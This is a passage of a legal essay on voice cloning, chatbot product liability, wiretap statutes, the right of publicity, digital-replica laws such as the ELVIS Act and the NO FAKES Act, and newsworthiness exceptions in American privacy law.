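The contract claim resembles the one in *Pollard*, except that Lovo's people had put the promise in writing. The copyright claim over the clones failed for much the same reason as claims to property in one's own face. Copyright in a sound recording covers the recorded sounds, and Congress expressly left people free to make new recordings that "imitate or simulate" them. Lovo's software produced new sentences in the actors' voices rather than replaying their recordings. Oetken concluded that the actors were in effect asking for copyright in their voices as such, which the law does not grant. The actors had also failed to explain, even in general terms, what training an AI model involves, so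 he could not tell whether the training infringed any right.

The most important ruling concerned the statute that New York passed in 1903, after *Roberson*. It originally covered names, portraits and pictures. Legislators added voices in 1995, long before anyone could clone one cheaply, so Oetken had to decide whether an imitation made by software counted as a person's voice. Lovo argued that it did not, because the legislature would not have needed its 2021 provision on "digital replicas" of dead people if the older sections already covered replicas of the living. Oetken answered that New York's highest court had already held, in a 2018 case about a video game, that a computer-generated image could be a "portrait", so the legislature had no reason to repeat the point for living people. He added that the word "voice" is if anything broader than "picture", because it does not suggest any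 particular medium.

In *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning*, Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami (2025), of the law firm Skadden, cite the case as evidence of how adaptable New York's statute is. That adaptability owes much to the legislators who amended the statute in 1995. Without their amendment, the actors would have had to argue that a sound is a "portrait or picture". New York's judges had extended those words to cartoons and composite drawings, but always to things a person could see. New York also has no common-law right to privacy to fall back on. Lehrman and Sage would still have had their contracts, but someone whose voice Lovo had copied from a podcast would have had no more protection than a woman photographed in the street in 1891.

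Oetken did extend the old rules himself on two other points. Lovo had sold the voices under invented names, and New York judges usually reject claims over fictional characters who merely resemble someone. Oetken held that a false name does not protect a company that has copied the whole voice, much as Mrs Schuman's name had not protected the Tribune. The deadline was harder, because a claim under section 51 expires one year after the first publication and Lovo had presented Sage's clone to investors in 2020. Judges make an exception when a publisher reissues the offending material, a rule that suits new editions of a book. Oetken thought it plausible that each new clip from the software was a republication. This is a reasonable reading, but it could expose a company to claims for as long as it offered the voice.

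The actors then rewrote their claim about training, and Lovo answered in September 2025 with a *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Oetken never ruled on the motion. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo filed for Chapter 7 liquidation and that Oetken halted the case on 28 May 2026, before a hearing planned for June. Lovo listed assets of $245,224 and debts of $17,788, though the debts presumably exclude anything it might owe the actors. No jury has decided whether the actors' allegations are true.

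### Chatbots as products

Product liability, a part of tort law, makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective goods. The claimant has to show that there was a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused an injury. Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service whose users chat with invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the service.

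The dispute was over the first element, whether the app was a product. Judges developed product liability for things like cars and power tools, and have generally refused to apply it to the ideas in a book. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for her complaints about the ideas expressed in the conversations. Conway also declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech.

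The division is sensible for age checks. It will be much harder to apply to a chatbot designed to behave like a romantic partner, because that design consists largely of the text users read. Garcia's case will not resolve the question, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and with families in other states. Conway's ruling is a trial judge's opinion and does not bind other judges. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, brought similar claims against OpenAI in August 2025 over his conversations with ChatGPT.

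### Chatbots as wiretaps

California passed its Invasion of Privacy Act in 1967 to stop people from tapping telephones. The act forbids outsiders from reading or learning the contents of a call in transit unless everyone on the line consents, and victims can claim $5,000 per violation. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had called companies such as Verizon and Hulu alleged that Google's software had monitored and transcribed the calls and suggested replies to the human agents.

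The claim depended on whether Google was an outsider to the calls. A company may take part in its own calls, and Google argued in effect that its software was a tool the companies used, like a tape recorder. Federal judges in California disagree on the test. Some treat a software supplier as an outsider only if it uses the calls for its own purposes, while others require only that it be able to. Judge Rita Lin took the second view in February 2025 and refused to dismiss the claim, because Google was allegedly able to use the calls to train its own AI models.

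Under Lin's reading, a supplier can satisfy the element even if it never used callers' words for its own purposes. One argument for this reading is that callers cannot see what happens to their words afterwards. But it extends the statute beyond physically tapping a phone line, and liability can be large because the statute sets a fixed sum for each violation. Judge Vince Chhabria, ruling in October 2025 on a claim about website tracking, called the act's language "a total mess" and urged the legislature to rewrite it.

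### Gaps, overlaps and a choice of response

The law professors Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard have tried to describe such disputes in terms that fit any technology. Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, argue that a new device usually brings back familiar kinds of legal doubt, of which they distinguish three:

- **Application.** Nobody is sure whether or how existing law covers the conduct. There may be a gap, where no rule seems to apply, or an overlap, where several do.
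- **Purpose.** A rule reaches too few cases or too many to do what it is for, which is Bennett Moses's problem of wrong scope.
- **Institution.** It is unclear which body has the authority or the competence to decide.

In 1890, existing law did not cover a snapshot taken by a stranger. By contrast, contract, copyright, false advertising and privacy law all potentially applied to Lovo's voice clones, and Judge Oetken devoted much of his opinion to working out which of them fit. The wiretap cases also raise doubts about whether the old statutes were meant to cover the new technology, and *Roberson* was mainly a dispute over whether courts or the legislature should create a right to privacy.

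After identifying the legal uncertainty, lawmakers can extend an old rule, create a new one or reconsider the whole scheme of regulation. Extending a rule depends on analogy, and Crootof and Ard warn that analogies can become fixed. Once judges have compared software to a tape recorder, later judges tend to reason about tape recorders instead of the software. Crootof and Ard recommend that judges spell out such comparisons and re-examine them regularly.

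Crootof and Ard also ask lawmakers to choose openly between a permissive approach, which allows a new practice until someone shows that it does harm, and a precautionary one, which restricts it until someone shows that it is safe. The choice determines who has to push for a change in the law. Under a permissive approach, the people harmed have to do so, and if they are scattered and poor, they may never manage it. New York law was permissive toward advertisers by default until Roberson's defeat led to the act of 1903.

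### Dickinson's case for relying on judges

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes the fullest recent argument for repurposing. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), he argues that legislators should hardly ever write laws for a particular technology, because general rules on contract, property, fraud and negligence already apply to it.

Dickinson's best example is defamation by chatbot. ChatGPT falsely told users that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Defamation requires someone to publish a false and damaging statement, with at least carelessness, but it has never required a human author. In 1983 a Georgia appeals court accepted that a telephone company could be liable for a directory that misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". Dickinson follows the law professor Eugene Volokh in reasoning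 that a company is in much the same position if it learns that its chatbot is defaming someone and could correct it but does not. Existing defamation law therefore covers this case without any stretching.

He is also persuasive about accidents. If a driverless car swerves and no one can find the reason, the victim may be unable to prove what went wrong. Judges have handled this problem before with a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets them presume carelessness when an accident ordinarily happens only through carelessness. In 2013 a federal judge allowed claims over Toyotas that accelerated by themselves to proceed, even though the claimant's expert could not identify the software defect. Judges could also adopt strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness.

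Dickinson also argues that legislators cannot know how people will use a new technology, and that the companies they consult will shape the rules to suit themselves. He describes how lobbyists softened California's privacy act of 2018. He adds that officials will enforce the rules selectively and that the rules will outlast the conditions they were written for. After judges had begun to handle elevator accidents under ordinary negligence law, legislatures passed detailed elevator codes, some of them silly. In 1901, for example, Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

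Dickinson's elevator cases are less reassuring than he suggests. He cites a Wisconsin decision of 1895 to show judges calmly refusing to treat elevators as specially dangerous. The claimant lost because he had no contract with the manufacturer, the same obstacle that defeated people whose portraits had passed to a third party. American judges did not begin to remove this obstacle generally until 1916, and did not adopt strict liability for products until the 1960s. The general rules Dickinson recommends for driverless cars exist because judges changed the older ones over some seventy years, while people were being injured.

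Dickinson's main example of a bad statute is also ambiguous. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to target people who broke into government and financial computers, and in 1996 extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. Prosecutors and employers then used its ban on exceeding "authorized access" against workers who had broken workplace computer rules. The Supreme Court stopped this only in 2021, by six votes to three, in the case of a police officer who had searched a license plate database for private reasons. Dickinson blames legislation aimed at a technology, but the disputed words were broad ones of the kind he usually prefers, and judges disagreed about them for years. A precise rule would have caused less trouble, so the example is at least as good a warning about lawyers stretching old rules.

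Dickinson accepts that new technology sometimes requires new law, but objects to statutes about particular devices. New York's 1903 act was not such a statute, since it never mentioned cameras. Lehrman and Sage needed the act, and that omission may be why Oetken could apply it to AI.

### Who pays for the wait

Test cases are slow. Peck had her portrait taken in 1904, and in 1909 she won only the right to a trial. Sage made her recordings in 2019, learned of the clone in 2023 and still had no verdict when Lovo went bankrupt in 2026. Dickinson thinks the delay is useful because judges decide on known facts after a harm has occurred. The delay is less useful to the person harmed, particularly when the defendant may go out of business before a ruling.

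Results also vary by state and by judge. The National Law Review notes that there is no federal right of publicity and that not every state has one, so other actors in Lehrman's position may have only their contracts to rely on. One federal judge in California may treat a software supplier as an eavesdropper, while another may treat the same supplier as a tool, like a tape recorder. State legislation does not remove these differences, but an act of Congress could.

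Some victims cannot use an old rule even when it fits. Lehrman discovered the copying because he happened to hear a particular podcast, and the customers on Fiverr had not given their real names. Someone who never hears the clone, or cannot find out who made it, cannot sue. A person who earned $400 for a recording would also struggle to pay for a federal lawsuit unless lawyers took the case in the hope of representing a large class. For injuries by AI systems where nobody can prove fault, Dickinson argues that the law does not owe everyone compensation and that private insurance can cover the loss. Insurance works tolerably well for car crashes, but it would not have stopped Lovo from selling the Kyle Snow voice.

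## From privacy to publicity: dignity, property and digital replicas

A man who hears a copy of his voice in a company's product may object because he does not want to speak for that company at any price, or because he is willing but expects a fee. American law provides a claim for each objection. Appropriation, one of Prosser's four privacy torts, compensates people for the distress of such a use. The right of publicity protects the money that a name or likeness can earn. The treatise writer J. Thomas McCarthy described appropriation as an injury to the psyche and infringement of the right of publicity as an "injury to the pocketbook".

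| | Appropriation as a privacy claim | Right of publicity |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Feelings and dignity | The commercial value of an identity |
| Who can sue | The person depicted | That person, or whoever has acquired the right |
| Can the person sell it? | No, but they can consent to a use | In many states, yes |
| Does it survive death? | Usually not | In many states, often for decades |

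Few states keep the two claims this far apart. New York's 1903 statute began as a privacy law, but actors and models now also use it to seek payment. California recognizes both claims and, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *California*, sorts cases by whether the injury was economic or personal. *Explaining right of publicity* (Rijo, 2026) cites a study that found 35 states had a right of publicity by 2020.

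### From Abigail Roberson to Gladys Loftus

Abigail Roberson sued because the use of her picture had humiliated her. Gladys Loftus also found her picture on posters around New York City, advertising a film, but she wanted payment for its use and did not say that the posters had shamed her. The legal historian Samantha Barbas, in *From Privacy to Publicity* (2013), uses the two women to show how the typical claim changed. By the 1950s most claimants, like Loftus, wanted payment. Barbas dates Loftus's suit to 1929, but the ruling in her footnote is from 1920, only eighteen years after Roberson lost.

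Scholars usually attribute the change to the rise of film stars. Judges reasoned that people who made a living from publicity could hardly be hurt by more of it, so stars had trouble winning privacy cases and needed another right. Barbas accepts this explanation but thinks it leaves out a change in how Americans felt about advertising. Respectable people had shunned advertisements in the 1890s because the middle class prized modesty and thrift. By the 1940s film stars were earning large sums from endorsements, which the public thought glamorous. A woman who claimed by then that an advertisement had disgraced her would have had more trouble persuading a judge.

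This explains well why claimants stopped asking for damages for shame, but not why their claims became something they could sell. Judges could have kept the right personal and awarded the unpaid fee, which Loftus had sought in a state that had only a privacy statute.

### Two gum companies and a right for sale

The right of publicity got its name from a lawsuit between two chewing-gum companies. Haelan Laboratories had paid baseball players for the exclusive right to use their photographs on cards. Topps knew about these deals but made agreements with some of the same players.

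Topps had a good defense under privacy law. A player's right to privacy belonged to him alone, so all he could give Haelan was a promise not to sue it, which Haelan could not enforce against Topps. The trial judge read the players' agreements this way.

In *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum* (1953), a federal appeals court reversed the lower court's decision. Judge Jerome Frank recognized a second right alongside privacy, which covers the "publicity value" of a person's photograph and lets that person grant one company the exclusive use of it. No baseball player was a party to the case, and nobody claimed that any player had suffered distress.

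The next year Melville Nimmer, then a lawyer at Paramount Pictures, published an article welcoming the ruling. He particularly liked that a person could assign the right, meaning transfer ownership of it, rather than only license others to use it. Film studios stood to gain a great deal from owning their stars' images, so he had a professional interest in the ruling.

Prosser's 1960 article on privacy gave the new view more authority. He thought that the intrusion tort protected peace of mind and that two of the other torts protected reputation. He wrote that the interest at stake in appropriation was "not so much a mental as a proprietary one". Lawyers who learned privacy law from Prosser therefore learned that part of it was close to property law.

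New York's judges did not agree. New York, where Haelan sued, still has no common-law right of publicity (Lemley, 2019, *Privacy, Property, and Publicity*).

### A cannonball, a singer and a robot

California enacted section 3344 of its Civil Code in 1971. It now forbids knowingly using another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising without consent. The claimant can recover her actual losses or $750, whichever is greater, plus the profits from the use. The minimum helps ordinary people, whose likenesses have no market price. But Right of Publicity Roadmap reports that California judges disagree about whether a living claimant must first show that her identity has commercial value, and that some treat the defendant's use as sufficient proof.

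The U.S. Supreme Court has decided only one right of publicity case, *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977). A television station had broadcast Hugo Zacchini's entire fifteen-second human cannonball act, and the justices ruled five to four that the First Amendment did not protect the station. The majority compared his right to patents and copyrights, which reward people for making things. That reasoning suits an act that takes years to perfect and makes money from admissions, but it is a poor fit for a person's face, which exists without any legal reward.

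In 1988 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, extended the right of publicity to imitations. Ford and its advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, had hired one of Bette Midler's former backup singers to imitate her in a car commercial. Midler could not rely on section 3344 because the commercial did not use her own voice. The court held that the companies had nevertheless appropriated her identity under California's common law, and a jury later awarded her $400,000.

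Four years later the same court went further and let Vanna White sue Samsung over an advertisement. It showed a robot in a blonde wig and gown beside a letter board like the one White turned on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. Nobody could have mistaken the robot for White, but the judges let her sue because it brought her to mind. When the court declined to reconsider, Judge Alex Kozinski complained in dissent that advertisers would now face "vague claims of 'appropriation of identity'". He had a point, since White was suing over a costume and a reference to her job, whereas Roberson had sued over a picture of her own face.

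The right also began to last beyond its owner's death. In 1979 the Supreme Court of California held that the film actor Bela Lugosi's rights in his image had ended when he died. The legislature responded in 1984 by creating a right that lasted 50 years after death, and in 1999 it extended the period to 70. According to Rijo, protection after death lasts 20 years in Virginia, 100 in Oklahoma and potentially forever in Tennessee.

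### Whether property was a mistake

In *The Right of Publicity* (2018), law professor Jennifer Rothman argues that judges never needed to treat identity as property. She cites early privacy cases in which well-known people won strong protection as evidence that stars were not helpless before *Haelan*. Businesses, however, had no way to hold a ballplayer to a single buyer until judges made the right transferable. Once the right resembled copyright, lawmakers extended it past death and to anything that evoked a celebrity. A stranger can now own the right to a person's identity, which Rothman thinks defeats the right's purpose. She would allow transfer only to certain living heirs and give freedom of speech much more weight.

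Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, supports most of these reforms but thinks Rothman's own historical account counts against her remedy. The early right to privacy already had features of property, and he calls it "poorly cabined, and intolerant of free speech" from the start. Dropping the property label would stop people from selling the right but would not narrow it. He also objects that she would count lost income as an injury. Anyone whose picture appears without permission can say they would have charged for it, so every unauthorized use would count as harm. Lemley would rather model the right on trademark law and forbid uses that deceive the public.

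The early cases support Lemley's argument about free speech. California's 1899 portrait ban and Justice Cobb's suspicion that a Georgia newspaper might need consent to print a likeness both arose from concern for privacy. Rothman better explains *Haelan*, a dispute between companies. However, Lemley's proposed rule against deception would protect listeners who recognize a voice but do little for an unknown person whose voice someone has copied. When Lovo sold a clone of Paul Lehrman's voice as "Kyle Snow", its customers had no reason to think that Lehrman was endorsing anything.

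### Four laws on digital replicas

A digital replica is a computer-made imitation realistic enough to pass for the real person. Lawmakers writing rules for replicas have to decide whether a person's right over their replica is personal or a form of property, much as judges did in the 1950s.

Tennessee, the home of the country music industry, acted first. Its Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act, which took effect in July 2024, added voices, real or simulated, to a 1984 statute that already treated identity as property. It also made people liable for distributing technology whose primary purpose is to reproduce an identifiable person's voice or likeness without authorization. Under the Act, record labels can enforce the rights of artists under exclusive contract to them.

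California passed two acts on digital replicas in September 2024. Assembly Bill 2602 covers contracts that let a replica do work the person would otherwise have done in person. It voids such a clause if the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the person negotiated without a lawyer or a union. Assembly Bill 1836 applies the right that survives death to replicas, with damages of at least $10,000. Films had previously been exempt from that right. AB 2602 is much closer to Rothman's view, because it protects people from signing away their own voices, while AB 1836 protects an inheritance.

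Congress has considered a national right since 2023 through the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act, or NO FAKES Act. The May 2026 version is the fourth, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). In *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, a statement from Senator Blackburn's office, Senator Chris Coons, a sponsor, said the bill would protect everyone, "Whether they're Tom Hanks or an 8th grader in Wilmington". The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill by early January 2027, when its term ends, the bill will lapse and the sponsors will need a fifth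 version.

The committee's text of the *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) calls the right "a property right" but bars people from assigning it while they are alive and creditors from taking it in bankruptcy. People can license their replicas for up to ten years at a time, in a signed document that describes the uses. These limits address part of Rothman's complaint. But the ten-year cap does not apply to licenses under a union agreement that covers replicas, and a company may keep using a recording made under a license after the license expires. After a person dies, the heirs can sell the right to anyone.

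Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, presented a bill in October 2026 after someone turned a photograph of her into a video without her consent. According to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026), the bill would ban sharing lifelike imitations of a person's appearance or voice without that person's agreement, and parliament still had to approve it. Stampe hoped it would take effect at the new year and make technology companies remove illegal imitations quickly, as B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports. World IP Review's *Denmark targets AI deepfakes with landmark personality rights bill* (2026) describes the result as automatic intellectual property rights for citizens, while Stampe speaks of a right to one's own body and voice. The Danish government is using a form of property right to protect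 personality, the interest that Warren and Brandeis wanted privacy law to protect.

| Law | Who can enforce it | Can people sign it away? | After death | Speech exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | The person, the heirs, some record labels | Yes, by outright sale | Potentially forever | News, criticism, satire and parody, as far as the First Amendment protects them |
| California's laws | The person, heirs or buyers | Yes, but some vague replica clauses are void | 70 years | News, sports and politics, plus a judge-made test for artistic works |
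| NO FAKES Act (a bill) | The person, heirs, licensees, some record labels | By license only, usually for up to 10 years | 10 years, renewable up to 70 | News, documentary, commentary, satire, parody and fleeting uses |
| Danish bill | Anyone imitated | By consenting to the sharing | 50 years in the government's 2025 draft | Satire, parody, and political or social criticism |

Under California's test for artistic works, courts ask whether the artist has transformed the likeness into something new. The state's supreme court found that drawings of the Three Stooges on T-shirts failed this test, but that a comic book based on two real musicians passed. A convincing replica will tend to fail, because it is made to change the likeness as little as possible.

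Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Danish exceptions for satire and criticism would not cover misinformation that posed serious dangers to others. Applying this limit would require someone to decide when satire, such as a joke about a minister, had become dangerous misinformation.

Critics of the NO FAKES Act worry more about how websites would behave. Under the bill, a website must take down a replica after a valid notice, and can owe up to $750,000 per work if it has not made a good-faith effort to comply. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, argues that websites will remove lawful material to be safe, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Judiciary Committee Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026). The procedure supports this worry. The person complaining can sign the notice electronically, but the person who posted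 the material needs a notarized physical signature to dispute it, and even then the website may choose not to put the material back. YouTube and TikTok nevertheless support the bill, as does the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose open letter drew more than 16,000 signatures.

### A famous singer

If a stranger uploaded a new song in the cloned voice of a famous singer who lives in Nashville, the singer would easily win a suit under the ELVIS Act. Under the NO FAKES Act, she could also have the song removed without suing. Labeling the voice "AI-generated" would not help the uploader, because the bill does not accept disclaimers as a defense. A parody of the singer would be lawful under both acts.

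Her record company could also sue under either law, even over a fan's tribute that merely amused her, if she had never formally authorized it. If the right protected only her feelings, the decision to sue would be hers. The sponsors included record companies because artists often license their recordings exclusively. A company that has paid for a voice loses money when others copy it, which is the argument that won in *Haelan*.

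The federal bill covers only computer-generated replicas, so it would not apply if the uploader had hired a human impersonator. A singer in California could still sue as Midler did, because the bill leaves in place state claims that existed on 2 January 2025 (Donaldson, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*).

### An unknown call-center worker

Suppose a company records a call-center worker's conversations, clones her voice and has the clone answer customers after she leaves. The publicity cases would help her little, because her voice has no market price and, although her lost wages might be considerable, the company would argue it could have replaced her with any synthetic voice.

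The NO FAKES Act would cover her in principle, since the right belongs to "each individual". She would have to show that the clone is "readily identifiable" as her, but the bill does not say to whom, which matters because her family would recognise the voice and customers would not. The bill also exempts a purely coincidental resemblance to someone who is not well known. That exception would not help an employer who had deliberately copied her, though it could defeat a claim against a supplier whose invented voice happened to sound like her. If she won, the company would owe at least $25,000 for each work containing the replica. She would not have to prove what her voice was worth, and a fixed sum would suit her much better than a share of the profits.

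Her contract is the bigger obstacle. If she had signed a clause describing the clone specifically, the company would have a valid license for up to ten years. If she had signed a vague one before the bill became law, the bill would not apply, because it exempts uses covered by older contracts. New York's judges made a similar exception for old photographs in 1908. In California, if she had no lawyer or union, she could challenge a vague clause under AB 2602, which is worded broadly enough to cover workers other than performers. But the employer could avoid this problem with future staff by describing the clone more carefully. Rothman's limits on transfer would not help her much, since she has only given permission and not transferred her rights. None of these laws requires a court to consider whether someone who needs the job is really free to refuse.

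### A dead actor

A studio might want to cast a digital replica of an actor who died in 2022 and had told friends he would hate the idea. His privacy claim ended at his death, as Mary Schuyler's did. In California, for seventy years after his death, the studio would need permission from whoever owns his rights, if his identity had commercial value when he died. It would not need that permission for a biographical film in which a living actor played him.

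His heirs could refuse or agree, and neither the California statutes nor the federal bill would require them to follow his wishes. He could protect himself only by leaving the right to someone he trusted.

Under the NO FAKES Act, the length of protection also depends on commerce. The heirs' right lasts ten years, and they can renew it for five years at a time only by showing active public use of the dead person's voice or likeness. The committee added a sentence that counts the sale of an actor's old films as such use, so a successful actor's family could block digital replicas of him for decades because his films were still on sale. The call-center worker's family would have no recordings on sale and would lose their right after ten years, although they might be just as upset to hear a replica of her voice answering the telephone. Neither law would now help the Lugosi family, who lost in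 court in 1979, because Bela Lugosi died in August 1956 and the seventy-year limit passed in 2026.

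## What the law left alone: pictures taken in public, news and collection

Most of the rights described so far restrict people who use a face or voice to sell something. In most of the United States, anyone may still photograph a stranger in the street and keep the picture, and a magazine may usually print it without asking. Judges allowed this printing mainly under the newsworthiness exception, which lets the press publish true material of public interest without consent. Warren and Brandeis proposed a version in 1890, chiefly with politicians in mind. Over the next century, judges widened it to cover almost anything readers might find interesting.

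### The prodigy and the magazine

William James Sidis lectured to Harvard mathematicians on four-dimensional bodies at the age of eleven, and in 1910 newspaper readers across the country knew his name. He disliked the attention, and as an adult he took clerical jobs, tried to hide his identity and collected streetcar transfers. In August 1937 The New Yorker published an article about him, subtitled "April Fool", that described the untidiness of his rented room in Boston, his curious laugh and his way of speaking. Sidis sued under the privacy law of five states and under New York's 1903 statute, but did not claim that the facts were wrong.

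In *Sidis v. FR Pub. Corporation* (1940), Judge Charles Clark of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit called the article "a ruthless exposure of a once public character" and accepted that it invaded Sidis's privacy by Warren and Brandeis's standards, but he declined to apply those standards. Clark thought that even an unwilling "public figure" had to accept some scrutiny, and that readers could still fairly wonder whether Sidis had fulfilled his childhood promise. He reasoned that people talk about their neighbors' misfortunes, and that a court would be unwise to keep such talk out of print. He left one limit, for revelations so intimate and unwarranted that they "outrage the community's notions of decency".

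Sidis also accused the magazine of malice. Clark answered by citing Warren and Brandeis's rule that ill will makes no difference. They had written that rule to stop publishers from using good motives as a defence. Clark rejected the New York claim because he held that a magazine printing true information does not use a name "for the purposes of trade", even though it sells copies.

Barbas (2012), in *The Sidis Case and the Origins of Modern Privacy Law*, calls this the first decision since the 1890s to weigh privacy against press freedom and side with the press. This slightly overstates its novelty, since Clark cited earlier newspaper victories in Kentucky and California. Those cases concerned current events, however, whereas Sidis had become famous 27 years before the article. Barbas also objects that the test leaves the decision to the press, because a magazine can create public interest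 in someone and then use that interest as its defense. The objection is weaker for Sidis, who was famous before The New Yorker existed, than for people nobody had heard of until a magazine printed their picture.

### The couple at the ice cream stand

John Gill and his wife ran an ice cream stand at the Farmers' Market in Los Angeles. A photographer for Harper's Bazaar took a picture of Gill with his arm around her at the counter. The magazine printed it in 1947, without the couple's consent, with a short piece in praise of love. In 1949 the Ladies' Home Journal reprinted it, also without their consent, beside an article that treated such couples as a bad example.

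In *Gill v. Hearst Publishing Co* (1953), a majority of the Supreme Court of California conceded that the picture had no particular news value but held that the constitution protects entertainment too. The Gills had taken up their pose in a public market, so the magazine had only shown it to "a somewhat larger public". The judges feared that if the Gills could object, no periodical could safely print pictures of a parade or a street scene. However, the majority let the Gills revise their complaint, because the picture and the unflattering article together might support a claim.

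Justice Jesse Carter dissented from the ruling on the picture by itself. He wrote that letting a few shoppers see you is not agreeing to be seen by millions of readers, and that a magazine that wanted an amorous couple could hire models. If going outdoors amounted to consent, a photographer could publish a picture of someone whose buttons had given way. The majority's exception for indecent pictures would have barred that one, but its reasoning about consent does not explain the exception. Carter thought parades were different because marchers put themselves on display, but this does not cover the spectators, whom a photographer cannot easily ask for consent.

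### *Time, Inc. v. Hill*

In September 1952, three escaped convicts held James Hill, his wife and their five children in their home near Philadelphia for nineteen hours. They treated the family politely and left them unharmed. The Hills moved to Connecticut and discouraged further publicity. Joseph Hayes then wrote a novel and a play, *The Desperate Hours*, in which the convicts beat a father and son. In 1955 Life magazine presented the play as a reenactment of the Hills' experience and photographed the actors in the family's old house. A draft of the article had called the play "somewhat fictionalized", but a copy editor removed that phrase.

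Hill sued under New York's statute, which judges there had extended to fictionalized accounts of real people, and eventually won $30,000. Richard Nixon, the future president, argued his case before the U.S. Supreme Court. According to Legal History Blog (2015), Justice Hugo Black, who believed that any restraint on the press was unconstitutional, persuaded colleagues to switch their votes, and the magazine then won a majority.

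In *Time, Inc. v. Hill* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court held that people in the news cannot recover damages for a false report on a matter of public interest unless the publisher knew it was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Justice William Brennan, writing for the Court, reasoned that every newspaper makes mistakes, and that editors who feared large verdicts for careless ones would also avoid lawful stories. He described "exposure of the self to others" as part of life in a civilized community.

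The ruling in the Hills' case was narrower than Legal History Blog's conclusion that they had no right to privacy against unwanted publicity. Brennan thought a jury could reasonably find that Life had known the truth, and he sent the case back to New York. He also left open whether a state may punish true revelations that outrage decency, but he quoted Kalven's question whether the privilege for news was so overpowering "as virtually to swallow the tort".

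Alben (2017), in *Privacy and the Press*, thinks claims like the Hills' would be much stronger if the Court had settled the libel cases first. In a 1964 libel case, the justices required public officials to prove deliberate or reckless falsehood, and three years later Brennan applied the same test to a private family. In 1974 the justices relaxed the test for private people who sue for libel. A private person can therefore win damages when a newspaper carelessly defames them, but under *Hill* a family cannot when a magazine carelessly distorts its ordeal. *Newsworthy*, Barbas's book on *Hill*, likewise finds no reason why press freedom had to prevail, and the switched votes support this view.

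### When a picture counts as news in New York

According to *Time Exposure* (2026), a survey by the law firm Phillips Nizer, New York's highest court has since settled on the rule that someone whose picture illustrates an article of public interest has no claim unless the picture has no real relationship to the article or the article is an advertisement in disguise. For example, a magazine illustrated an article about the last Irish immigrants with a cover picture of a man dressed in Irish style for the St. Patrick's Day parade. He lost his case even though he was not Irish.

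Two other cases show what the rule protects. A fourteen-year-old model sued after her photograph was used to illustrate a letter from a girl who had got drunk and had sex with three boys. She lost because the topic was newsworthy and the picture suited it. In 1984 the same court let Susan Cohen sue over an advertisement for a cellulite treatment that showed her and her small daughter naked from behind. Their faces were not visible, but their build and posture might identify them. Cohen could sue only because the picture was used to sell a product, although the model probably suffered worse embarrassment, since readers could see her face beside the story.

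### Art from the street and through the window

Between 1999 and 2001, the photographer Philip-Lorca diCorcia set up lights at one spot in Times Square and took pictures of passers-by who did not know he was there. One of them was Erno Nussenzweig, a Hasidic Jew who believed that public and commercial use of his image broke the commandment against graven images. A gallery exhibited the portrait in September 2001 and sold ten prints for a total of about $240,000. Nussenzweig learned of the portrait only in 2005, because reviews of the exhibition had appeared in publications that did not circulate much in his community.

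Justice Judith Gische dismissed Nussenzweig's suit in *Nussenzweig v DiCorcia* (2006), decided by the New York Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name. She held that he had sued too late, because the one-year deadline ran from the first publication whether or not he knew of it, and that the 1903 statute also did not cover art. In the New York Appellate Division's *Nussenzweig v diCorcia* (2007), three of the five judges relied on the deadline alone. The other two would also have ruled for diCorcia on free-speech grounds. Their opinion cited a Museum of Modern Art curator's testimony that street photographers could almost never get permission, and that requiring it would have deprived the public of many of the most admired photographs of the last century.

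That argument does not apply to Arne Svenson. For about a year, he used a telephoto lens to photograph the residents of a glass-fronted building from the shadows of his apartment across the street. Martha Foster and her husband learned from media coverage that his exhibition included pictures of their children, aged three and one. Svenson and his gallery withdrew the pictures after the family's lawyers wrote to them, but television programs still showed the daughter's face, and other media revealed the building's address.

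The Fosters lost in New York's Appellate Division. In *Foster v Svenson* (2015), Justice Dianne Renwick extended the exception for news to art and held that it applied even to pictures taken secretly and for profit. She called the photography a "technological home invasion" and asked the legislature to reconsider the law. Legislators proposed bills against recording people inside their homes, according to Mondaq's *Can a Visual Artist Use Another Person's Image in Visual Art*, but Phillips Nizer's survey of March 2026 still lists *Foster* as the rule for art photographs. In a state that recognizes the tort of intrusion, as Wyoming did in the case of the rented computers, the Fosters could have sued Svenson for taking the pictures, whatever he did with them afterwards.

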